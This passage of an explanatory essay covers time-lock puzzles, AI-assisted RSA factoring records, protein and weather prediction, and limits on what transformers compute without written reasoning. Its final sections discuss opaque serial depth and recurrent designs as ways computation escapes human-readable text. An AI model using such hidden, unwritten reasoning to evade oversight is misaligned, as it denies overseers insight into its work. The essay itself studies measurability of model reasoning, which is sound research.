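The third value is 3 because 16² is 256, which leaves 3 on division by 253. The answer is 71.

The author knows the factors, so can calculate φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), here 10 × 22 = 220. By Euler's theorem, 2²²⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 253, so subtracting 220 from the exponent doesn't change the result. The exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1024, which leaves remainder 144 when divided by 220, so the answer is 2¹⁴⁴ mod 253. Since 144 = 128 + 16, we can multiply the remainders of 2¹²⁸ and 2¹⁶, which are 36 and 9. Their product is 324, which leaves remainder 71 when divided by 253, so the answer is 71.

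With ten squarings the shortcut saves almost nothing. But if t is a million, the author needs only about twenty steps to find that 2^1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 220, and a few more to find that 2⁵⁶ mod 253 = 163. The amount of work grows with the number of digits in t for the author, but with t itself for everyone else.

The small example is also weak because its values repeat every 20 squarings, so a solver could notice the cycle and skip ahead. According to Rivest and colleagues, large primes chosen at random should almost always avoid short cycles.

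Finding φ(n) is as hard as factoring n. Anyone who knew that φ(253) is 220 could work out that p + q = 253 − 220 + 1 = 34, and the two numbers that add up to 34 and multiply to 253 are 11 and 23. A predictor that receives a large n has all the information the shortcut requires, and the method is well known, but the predictor can't use it unless it can factor n.

### Eighty trillion squarings

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary with a time capsule. Ronald Rivest set a puzzle, called LCS35, that was supposed to keep the capsule closed for another 35 years. Solving it required roughly 80 trillion squarings, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. In the program that created the puzzle, Rivest (1999) assumed that a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second. At that speed the puzzle would have taken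 about 850 years, so the 35-year target relied on computers becoming much faster.

*LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) records that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the solution on 15 April 2019, sooner than Rivest had expected. ScienceBlogs (2019) reported that Fabrot used one core of a home PC and a free arithmetic library. Rivest gives the computing time as three years and three months, and MIT CSAIL gives it as three and a half years, so most of the twenty years since 1999 had passed before Fabrot started. Either figure implies about 750,000 squarings a second, roughly 250 times the speed assumed in 1999.

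A team called Cryptophage finished on 10 May 2019 after only two months of computing, which works out to about 15 million squarings a second, twenty times Fabrot's speed. It used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task, and a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk, according to My TechDecisions. Rivest and colleagues had noted in 1996 that each squaring might allow a little parallel work, but neither solver skipped any squarings.

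In 2019, Rivest published a successor to LCS35 that requires 2⁵⁶ squarings and uses a 3,072-bit n, up from about 2,048 bits, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* estimates that it will take 15 years or more. Finishing in 15 years would require about 150 million squarings a second, ten times Cryptophage's speed, with longer numbers.

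A language model can now give the LCS35 message without squaring anything, because Rivest's slides include it. Before 2019, no published text contained the message. A model doing one squaring per token at 100 tokens a second would have needed about 25,000 years to calculate it, and a single forward pass is far too shallow to do the calculation. A correct answer in 2018 would therefore have been strong evidence that the model had the factors, a leaked solution or a method unknown to cryptographers.

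### Nobody has proved that the squarings are necessary

The puzzle relies on the sequential squaring assumption. Under this assumption, nobody without the factors of n can compute 2^(2^t) mod n in much less time than t squarings take, however many processors they use. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that there "seems to be no faster way".

The assumption could fail if someone found a fast way to factor n. A large enough quantum computer would do this. The assumption could also fail if someone found a way to skip squarings without factoring, since the proof that φ(n) is as hard to find as the factors does not show that a solver needs φ(n). The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems require many steps, but not that this is one of them. The November 2026 proofs about the permanent do not settle the matter either. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP still needs new mathematical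 methods, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). Even a proof that P≠NP would leave open whether factoring is hard, because factoring could be one of the easier problems in NP.

The main evidence for the assumption is that people have looked for a faster method and not found one. Much of the cryptography that uses built-in delays depends on this assumption. In *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings*, Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues (2015) counted only one earlier construction of time-lock puzzles in 22 years. HAIC (2025) reports that virtually all efficient schemes, except those meant to resist quantum computers, still depend on the hardness of one problem or its variants.

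Similar assumptions have failed. MinRoot is a delay function that repeatedly takes fifth roots modulo a known prime, and developers planned to use it in the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Leurent, 2024) quotes its security claim, that even 2¹²⁸ processors would speed it up at most twofold, and shows that parallel computation can shorten the root calculation. The attack searches for a way to write the number as a product of small primes, then multiplies together the roots of those primes, which can be computed in advance. This attack doesn't carry over to squaring modulo an n with unknown factors, but it shows that designers can mistakenly believe a chain of steps is unavoidable.

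### A short proof of a long calculation

Rivest could easily check Fabrot's answer because, as the puzzle's author, he could use the shortcut. Other people would have had to repeat the squarings or trust someone. A verifiable delay function removes this difficulty. *On Verifiable Delay Functions from Time-Lock Puzzles* (Abusalah, Azari and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that is slow to compute, even in parallel, but quick to verify with a short proof. *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, 2024) compares two versions based on repeated squaring, one by Krzysztof Pietrzak and one by Benjamin Wesolowski.

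In Wesolowski's version, the solver announces the answer, and only then does the checker pick a random prime. Suppose the answer is 71 from the example above, and the prime is 7. Dividing the exponent by 7 gives 1024 = 7 × 146 + 2, so

2¹⁰²⁴ = (2¹⁴⁶)⁷ × 2².

The solver sends 2¹⁴⁶ mod 253, which is 31, as the proof. The checker independently finds the remainder 2, then calculates 31⁷ × 2² mod 253 and gets 71, which matches the claimed answer. In practice the prime has a couple of hundred bits, and the check takes a few hundred multiplications even if the answer took trillions. To get a false answer accepted, a cheat would generally have to find a root modulo n that nobody knows how to find without n's factors. Anyone who has the factors can fake a proof, so whoever creates n must destroy the factors.

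In Pietrzak's version, the solver reveals the halfway value, here 81. This splits the claim that ten squarings lead from 2 to 71 into two claims, that five squarings lead from 2 to 81 and that five more lead from 81 to 71. The checker picks a random number, say 3, and uses it to merge the two. The starting points combine to 2³ × 81, which leaves 142, and the end points combine to 81³ × 71, which leaves 144. The merged claim, that five squarings lead from 142 to 144, is true. Repeated halving would reduce 80 trillion squarings to a handful in about 46 rounds.

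In both versions the verdict is one number, the argument is a short proof, and the transcript would contain every intermediate value. The checker never needs the transcript, but the solver still has to do the squarings before producing the proof. So a short argument can exist even if there is no quick way to find it. These proofs only certify that the answer is correct, whereas the battery funder wants an argument that explains why one electrolyte outlasts the others.

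### Factoring became cheaper in 2026

Anyone who factors n can use the shortcut. The best known method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers is the general number field sieve, which looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n. In the small example, 236² and 6² both leave 36 when divided by 253, and the difference between 236 and 6, which is 230, shares the factor 23 with 253. When n is large, nobody finds such a pair by chance, so the sieve collects billions of partial matches and combines them.

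The usual test cases are the RSA numbers, products of two secret primes that the company RSA Security published as a challenge. Factoring the 829-bit RSA-250 in 2020 took about 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that record, told Scientific American that the next number, RSA-260, should take roughly three times as much computation (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

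Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits, on 3 September 2026. The computation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo). (A GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel.) AI coding agents helped Lu adapt open-source software to GPUs and tune it. Lu reported that this made the sieving, the most expensive stage, about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method, without any new factoring algorithm. On 19 September, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

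In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind worked with cryptographers to find a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys. However, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

LCS35's n has about 2,048 bits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring a number of that size is about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896, which would mean roughly a trillion GPU-years. Fabrot did the squarings in a little over three years on one core, so for LCS35 repeated squaring takes far less computation than factoring n to find the shortcut. Engineering alone would need ten or eleven more tenfold savings like Lu's to eliminate that difference, although a better algorithm could do it at once.

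If Rivest had chosen an 896-bit n, anyone with enough GPUs could now factor it and open the puzzle in about ten days, even if t were a thousand times larger. Most of the sieving can run on many machines at once. Factoring n therefore replaces a long chain of steps with a job that more hardware can speed up, which Rivest designed the puzzle to prevent.

### How far research resembles the puzzle

Rivest and colleagues designed the puzzle so that, as far as anyone knows, even a solver who has done 79 trillion of the 80 trillion squarings can't infer anything useful about the final number. Their method is a variation on the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits by repeated squaring. A forecaster who doesn't know the factors can therefore do little better than guess each bit of the answer, much as with the centre column of Rule 30.

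Most research questions, unlike repeated squaring, weren't designed to make early results uninformative. Two years into the battery programme, cells using one electrolyte may already have lost half their capacity, which makes that electrolyte unlikely to win. Tests on related materials also change the odds, and mathematicians often have evidence for a conjecture before they have a proof.

Research is most like the puzzle when each step depends on the exact result of the one before, as may be true of the cracks that determine when a particular battery cell fails. But a rough result is often enough to choose the next experiment.

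Research is harder in one respect. Everyone knows that the puzzle has a shortcut, whereas a battery researcher can't be sure that any simple theory of ageing exists. If one does, it would be useful in the same way as the factors of n. Whoever factors n can find the answer for every t, not just the published one, so they have to do the hard work only once. A theory of ageing might take more work to discover than a ten-year test of three electrolytes, but it could predict the lifetimes of electrolytes that nobody has made.

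## Protein structure: the end state without the path

Researchers have found a shortcut for predicting the outcome of protein folding without first working out a simple theory of how folding happens. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists usually care more about the shape than about how the chain reached it.

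### A trillion steps or one run of a network

Molecular dynamics simulates the path a protein takes as it folds. A program calculates the force on every atom from the positions of the others, moves the atoms slightly according to Newton's laws, and repeats. The steps have to be tiny because chemical bonds vibrate fast. *ILVES* (2025), a paper on simulation methods, gives the usual rule of at least five steps per vibration. The fastest bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a step can last only about two femtoseconds. Simulating a millisecond of folding therefore takes on the order of 10¹² steps.

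*Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (Shaw, Dror and colleagues, 2009) reported a 1,031-microsecond simulation of a small protein called BPTI and the water around it, 17,758 particles in all. The team ran it on Anton, a supercomputer they had built for the purpose. Each step covered 2.5 femtoseconds, so the simulation took about 400 billion steps, or more than three months at Anton's speed of 9.8 simulated microseconds a day. BPTI was already folded, but simulating an unfolded chain takes just as many steps per millisecond. More processors can share out the atoms within a step, but each step depends on the result of the previous one, as in repeated squaring.

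Running many simulations in parallel can still help, because folding often begins after a random wait. *Molecular simulation of ab initio protein folding for a millisecond folder NTL9(1-39)* (2010) describes simulations, each up to about 40 microseconds long, of a protein that takes about 1.5 milliseconds to fold. The protein folded in a few of them. If the wait is completely random, it should fold in roughly one of every 40 runs of that length.

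AlphaFold 3, a neural network system from Google DeepMind, takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and outputs a position for every atom without calculating any of this motion. In UCSF RBVI's *Speeding up AlphaFold 3 MSA calculation*, a protein of 602 amino acids took about five minutes of searching databases for related sequences, then 65 seconds in the network. *AlphaFast*, by Perry, Kim and Romero, cut the total to eight seconds per protein on four GPUs.

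Such predictions only recently became accurate. In CASP, a biennial contest in structure prediction, the average score on proteins without a known template rose from 52.9 out of 100 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1 in 2020. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) examined whether AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs reached the final shape by imitating folding. The study extracted the intermediate structures that the programs produced for 170 proteins, 90 of which fold in a single step and 80 through intermediate stages. In pairs with one protein of each kind, the best program's intermediate structures identified the single-step folder about 68% of the time, while chain length alone identified it 74% of the time. The programs' intermediate structures therefore corresponded poorly to the stages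 of real folding.

### Why the path doesn't matter

The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's normal shape is the one with the lowest free energy in its surroundings, so its sequence of amino acids determines its shape. Free energy combines energy with disorder, and molecules tend to settle where it is lowest. A chain can't find that state by trying every shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes. Forces between the atoms push the chain towards low-energy shapes, much as a ball rolls towards the bottom of a rough bowl, so chains that start in very different tangles can end up in the same shape. Cells also contain chaperones, proteins that help others fold. According to *Dynamic Protein Structure Paradox* (2026), they change how fast the chain folds and keep it off wrong routes without changing the underlying thermodynamics.

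The atoms' exact movements, by contrast, are unpredictable in practice. Shaw and colleagues note that any two simulations diverge unless they are identical to the last bit. Yet when the team simulated the protein GB3 for a microsecond on two different machines, each of 55 amino acids moved nearly as much in one run as in the other.

Amyloid fibrils, which are very stable stacks of protein molecules, are a hard case for Anfinsen's proposal. Jiang and Eisenberg (2025) discuss them in *To What Extent is Anfinsen’s Thermodynamic Hypothesis Consistent With the Formation*. The same sequence can form fibrils with several different structures, so the sequence alone does not determine which structure appears.

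A predictor can ignore the folding path because the protein converges on one shape, but the predictor still has to find that shape. Much of the information comes from evolution. When a mutation enlarges one of two amino acids that touch in the folded protein, the protein may work better if the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years such pairs change together, and comparing related sequences from many species reveals them. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98% of the pairs that evolve together lie close to each other in the folded protein. AlphaFold also trained on structures that laboratories had already solved, so decades of experiments and a large training computation came before each quick answer.

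### Proteins that break the usual patterns

Some proteins, perhaps 4–5% according to Lee and Porter, have more than one stable fold. For example, one end of the protein RfaH changes from spirals to flat sheets when RfaH binds to its partners in the cell. In 2024, researchers tested versions of AlphaFold on 92 such proteins whose second fold was in the training data. The models predicted that fold for only 35% of them, even with about 300,000 attempts in total. When the second fold was missing from the training data, they predicted it for one of seven proteins.

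Researchers disagree about what explains the successes. Wayment-Steele and colleagues argued that AlphaFold 2 can infer both folds from evolutionary evidence when given suitable groups of related sequences. Lee and Porter gave 12 of those groups to CFold, a version of the same network whose training data left out the second folds. None of the 1,200 structures it predicted matched experiment. But with the full set of related sequences, CFold predicted one correct fold each for RfaH and another protein, Mad2. This suggests that the network can infer a protein's main fold from evolution but usually needs the second one in its training data. The evidence isn't conclusive, because CFold trained on less data and may be a weaker model.

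Mutations are a more direct test of the same weakness. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing changes that should do the most damage. They measured how much AlphaFold 3's predictions changed, using a similarity score on which 0.5 or more means the same overall fold. With 40% of the amino acids replaced, single-chain proteins still scored above 0.5 on average. With 20% replaced, AlphaFold 3's average confidence was 0.62, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction. The team also mutated 15 fold-switching proteins at sites where experiments had shown that changes trigger the switch, and the predictions again hardly changed.

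This comparison was with AlphaFold 3's own earlier predictions, so nobody knows how the mutated proteins would really fold. Natural relatives often share a fold with even fewer amino acids in common, but natural selection removed the changes that would have ruined those proteins. Feldman and colleagues picked changes that should ruin the fold. The results were about the same for proteins without a close relative in the training data, so AlphaFold 3 can't merely be reproducing one similar structure. A damaged sequence may still lead the database search to the original family, whose evolutionary record reflects the original fold. ESMFold, which doesn't look up related sequences, changed its predictions much sooner.

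The models' predictions conflict with physics most clearly at binding sites, the pockets where proteins hold other molecules. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) started with an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removed the positive charges that had held the negatively charged ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put ATP at much the same position in the pocket. The researchers then filled the pocket with 11 bulky rings that should have pushed the ATP out, but two of the models left it entirely inside, in some cases with atoms overlapping.

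They repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein complexes. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% placed the bound molecule correctly in the original protein. After the changes to the pocket, between 42% and 52% still showed it in the old position. Masters and colleagues didn't check in a laboratory whether the molecules had stopped binding, and the glycine versions might still attract them weakly, but predictions with overlapping atoms are harder to defend. The models did show some sensitivity. When the researchers gradually altered a sugar molecule so that it no longer fitted its pocket, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it outwards.

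A predictor of research could fail in the same way. If most published studies favour the second electrolyte, a model might keep predicting that it will win even after the funder removes the additive that made it stable. An easy way to test whether the model's prediction depends on a detail is to change one that should reverse the result.

### Weather has no final shape

Unlike a protein, the weather never settles into a final state. If the air starts out slightly differently, the storms three weeks later will be in different places, and the two histories will not converge again. Learned weather models therefore still move forward through time, but in large steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used one called AIFS in its daily forecasting since February 2025. ECMWF (2026) announced that version 2 went live on 12 May 2026 alongside an update to the centre's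 physics-based model.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how the previous version worked. The model predicted the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier, then used that prediction as input for the next step. A ten-day forecast took 40 steps and about two and a half minutes on one GPU. Physics-based models typically advance a few minutes per step.

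Larger steps reduce the computation a forecast needs, but detailed predictions still lose their skill after roughly two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days, making them about seven times larger after two weeks. They challenge this limit using GraphCast, another learned model. They repeatedly adjusted its starting conditions until it reproduced the weather of 2020 with some skill for 33 days, but they had to know the later weather to do so. The adjustments cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86%, but that of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, so part of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's mistakes. The true limit may lie beyond two weeks, but nobody has shown how to find such starting conditions in time for a real forecast.

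Ignoring small details can even improve a forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different step lengths. The version with 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days, and the one with one-hour steps for only 2.0. Running a network 24 times as often also gives its errors more chances to build up, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the small details caused the difference. The team's experiments on a simple set of equations, with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones, are better evidence. Networks trained on all the variables in short steps predicted the slow ones about seven times worse than networks trained only on the slow ones in longer steps. When the fast variables were left out, errors grew slowly even with the shortest steps.

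Unlike the coarse-grainings of cellular automata, this simplification is not exact, because the fast variables eventually affect the slow ones. It works for some days and then fails. Averages can be predicted further ahead. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next January, but the month will almost certainly be colder than July.

### Discoveries that several people made

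An outcome is convergent if many different routes lead to it, as with the fold of most proteins, and path-dependent if small differences along the way change it, as with rain on a particular day. A predictor can ignore the route to a convergent outcome but may still have a lot to compute, as with Rule 30's centre column. Protein predictors could answer quickly because evolution and earlier experiments had left so much evidence about the end state.

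Multiple discovery, when people find the same thing independently, is a good sign of convergence in research. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley both isolated oxygen in the 1770s. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If either person in one of these pairs had died young, the discovery would probably still have come.

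Such cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The discoverers often shared books, instruments and teachers, so they may have agreed because they had followed similar paths. Historians also record discoveries that two people made more reliably than ones that everybody missed. Agreement is stronger evidence when the discoverers took different paths. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg described atoms with tables of numbers, and in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger described them with waves. Physicists soon showed that the two theories make the same predictions.

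The formalism and the names, though, depended on who was doing the work. Students still write derivatives in both Leibniz's notation and Newton's. Antoine Lavoisier chose the name "oxygen", from Greek words for "acid-former", because he wrongly believed that every acid contains it. Researchers can also take longer to agree on an explanation than on an observation. Priestley had the same gas as Lavoisier, but explained it with the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston.

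The order and timing of discoveries can depend on accidents too. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when several botanists reported similar results. Anyone who crossed the right pea plants and counted the offspring could have found Mendel's ratio of three to one, but no one could have predicted from the ratio that biologists would take 34 years to notice it. A model predicting future research is more likely to get such a ratio right than the date, the discoverer or the terminology. It could describe a finding correctly in today's terms and still match almost none of the wording in the paper that eventually announces it.

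## Long arithmetic answered without written steps

When a language model can write only a short answer to a long calculation, it has to do nearly all the work in a single forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so the model should fail if the calculation requires a long enough chain of dependent steps. But many calculations that people do one step at a time, including ordinary arithmetic, can be rearranged to shorten that chain.

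A pupil adding 4,738 and 5,269 starts on the right, gets 17, carries 1, and then has to carry 1 in every other column too, which gives 10,007. A circuit can process all the columns at once instead of one after another. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always passes on a carry, one that adds up to 8 or less never does, and one that adds up to exactly 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. Whether a carry reaches the thousands therefore depends only on the nearest column to the right that doesn't add up to 9. Here that is the units column, which adds up to 17, so there is a carry.

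Multiplication and division also have fast parallel methods, though more complicated ones. A model that gets a 20-digit multiplication wrong in one pass may therefore have enough layers for the parallel method but never have learned it.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists study the limits of a fixed number of layers by asking which problems the network can still solve as its input grows without bound. They compare the network with two classes of circuits, AC⁰ and TC⁰, both of constant depth and polynomial size. AC⁰ circuits use NOT gates, plus AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ circuits also have gates that check whether at least a given number of inputs are 1, so they can count.

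The class that applies to a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, depends on its numerical precision. Each layer lets a token draw on all earlier tokens by adding up their contributions. If every number has a fixed number of bits, the network must round the total and loses count on long inputs. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that such transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰. Earlier work had shown that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if their precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. The difference matters even for simple questions, since TC⁰ circuits can tell whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s, and no AC⁰ family of circuits can.

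Writing out steps removes the limit. Li and colleagues proved that with T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. Each written token records the output of one gate, and later passes look up the values they need. In their experiments, writing out intermediate steps made small transformers much more accurate, especially those with few layers. The tasks included repeated squaring, the calculation behind Rivest's time-lock puzzle.

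*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (ICLR 2026) calls a problem inherently serial only if it lies outside NC, which means that even circuits whose depth grows as a power of log n can't solve it. The paper's candidates include predicting cellular automata, tracking many bodies that pull on one another, and planning long sequences of decisions. It argues that models will need more sequential steps for such problems and that adding parallel hardware won't be enough. This argument depends on the unproved conjecture that P-complete problems have no highly parallel solution. Many problems that are too deep for a fixed number of layers are still far from serial by this stricter standard.

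### Five cups and a ball

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied such problems in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. These automata are machines with a fixed number of states that read a string of symbols, and each symbol determines how the state changes. For example, in a game with a ball under one of several cups, the state is the ball's position and each symbol is an instruction to rearrange the cups.

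A network can work out where the ball ends up without following it through each shuffle in turn. Two shuffles in a row amount to one larger shuffle, which can be worked out without knowing where the ball is. The network can therefore combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one shuffle remains. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The same method works for every automaton of this kind, because any stretch of symbols can be represented by a table that lists the state each starting state leads to.

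For many automata, even a constant number of layers is enough. For a lamp with one switch, the model only needs to work out whether the number of presses is odd. Liu and colleagues showed that a large class of automata can be broken down into simple parts like the lamp, and the game with four cups belongs to that class.

In 1989 the computer scientist David Barrington showed that shuffles of five objects, such as cups, can imitate logic gates. Suppose someone performs shuffle p, then q, then undoes p, then undoes q. If either shuffle is left out, along with its undoing, the cups end up where they started. If both are performed and their order matters, some cups end up in new positions. The result therefore shows whether both shuffles were present, as an AND gate would. With five cups, one can choose p and q so that the leftover shuffle can be used in the next gate, for as many levels as needed.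 With four or fewer, repeating this process eventually returns every cup to where it started.

A long enough game with five cups can therefore encode any circuit of two-input gates whose depth is proportional to log n. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve the game at every length, constant-depth circuits could compute everything these deeper circuits can, which most complexity theorists doubt.

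Ten rounds could fit into a network with dozens of layers, so the theory doesn't imply that a particular model will fail on a thousand shuffles. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the method. In experiments, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training did lead transformers to shortcuts, but a model using them could be almost perfect on strings like those in its training data and still fail on strings that were longer or contained a different mix of symbols.

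### Counting the depth of a real network

Applying these ideas to a particular model requires a measure of its depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes one. It treats the network as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The network's depth is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The paper limits the circuit's size to a polynomial in the number of parameters, because otherwise a table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit.

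They then mark the points where the computation passes through something a person can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens in the prompt and the tokens the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the longest stretch of computation between two such points. Within a forward pass, later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but the model can only send a result back to the early layers by writing a token. The longest stretch is therefore one forward pass, however long the answer is.

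The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and replaces negative values with zero (one step), which makes 2.
- The second multiplies four values by weights (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and replaces negative values with zero (one step), which makes 4.
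- The output multiplies four values by weights (one step) and adds the products (two steps), which makes 3.

The total is 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
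| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 steps, since the network adds up contributions from earlier tokens in pairs.

The largest version of Gemma has 62 layers, so a depth of 11,662 works out to about 190 steps per layer. Many of those steps just add up long lists of numbers, so the depth doesn't mean that Gemma can make 11,662 inferences without written steps. The figures are also upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and a trained network may use little of the available depth.

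The count depends on the convention too. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses a similar measure but allows each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values. Its rule of thumb for a standard transformer is

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where D is the number of values the network holds for each token and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For Gemma 3 27B this gives about 5,300, less than half the figure in the table. Such numbers are useful for comparing designs under one convention, but not for saying how many steps a particular model can think ahead.

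Comparisons need care even within one convention. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program to calculate the bounds, and its results are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its subnetworks for each token, the program gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth, although much of the difference arises because their example had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48.

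A low bound on a network's depth would support a strong conclusion about its limits. For example, planning when actions have uncertain results is P-complete, so a very shallow network should struggle to plan far ahead in one pass. It is less clear whether current models are shallow enough for this to matter. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving asked specialists in circuit complexity, who agreed that a bound has to be very low to be of much use. Irving called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound", according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026).

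### How recurrence changes the bound

Depth grows much faster if information can flow from late layers back to early ones without passing through text. In one proposed design, the model feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of writing a token. If Gemma 3 27B took a thousand such hidden steps before answering, the bound on its depth would rise from 11,662 to nearly 12 million.

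A looped transformer is a milder case. It passes the data through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. If the block is the whole network, running it k times multiplies the depth by k, so running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 different layers once.

Even when the number of loops per token is limited, a chain of computation can sometimes continue from one token to the next. Geiping and colleagues (2025) described a memory-saving version of their model in which the early loops for one token can read what the late loops for previous tokens stored. The maximum length of the chain therefore grows with the text.

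By contrast, some networks that look serial can be computed in parallel. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, usually updates an internal state as it reads each token. According to Redwood Research, an equivalent parallel calculation adds only a logarithmic factor to the depth. As with the cups, one can combine successive updates in pairs before knowing the state they will act on. A traditional recurrent network applies a more complicated function at every step, and nobody knows a general way to merge those functions.

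Redwood Research found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000 by its count, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. Developers have mostly made models do more serial work by having them write more.

### What models can do before they write anything

Depth bounds concern what a network might be able to compute, but researchers have also measured what models actually do. In *Think Fast* (June 2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues tested language models without a chain of thought on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They estimated how long each question takes a person, then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, the length at which it gets half the questions right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with an uncertainty range from under one minute to about an hour. The researchers' median forecast was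 that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could do far more without written reasoning than its predecessors could, even on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. The UK AI Security Institute measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the figure might be too high if some of the problems had been in Astra's training data.

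A follow-up to *Think Fast*, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, ran Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard questions to show where it fails. A direct fit to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all ten. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their own guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

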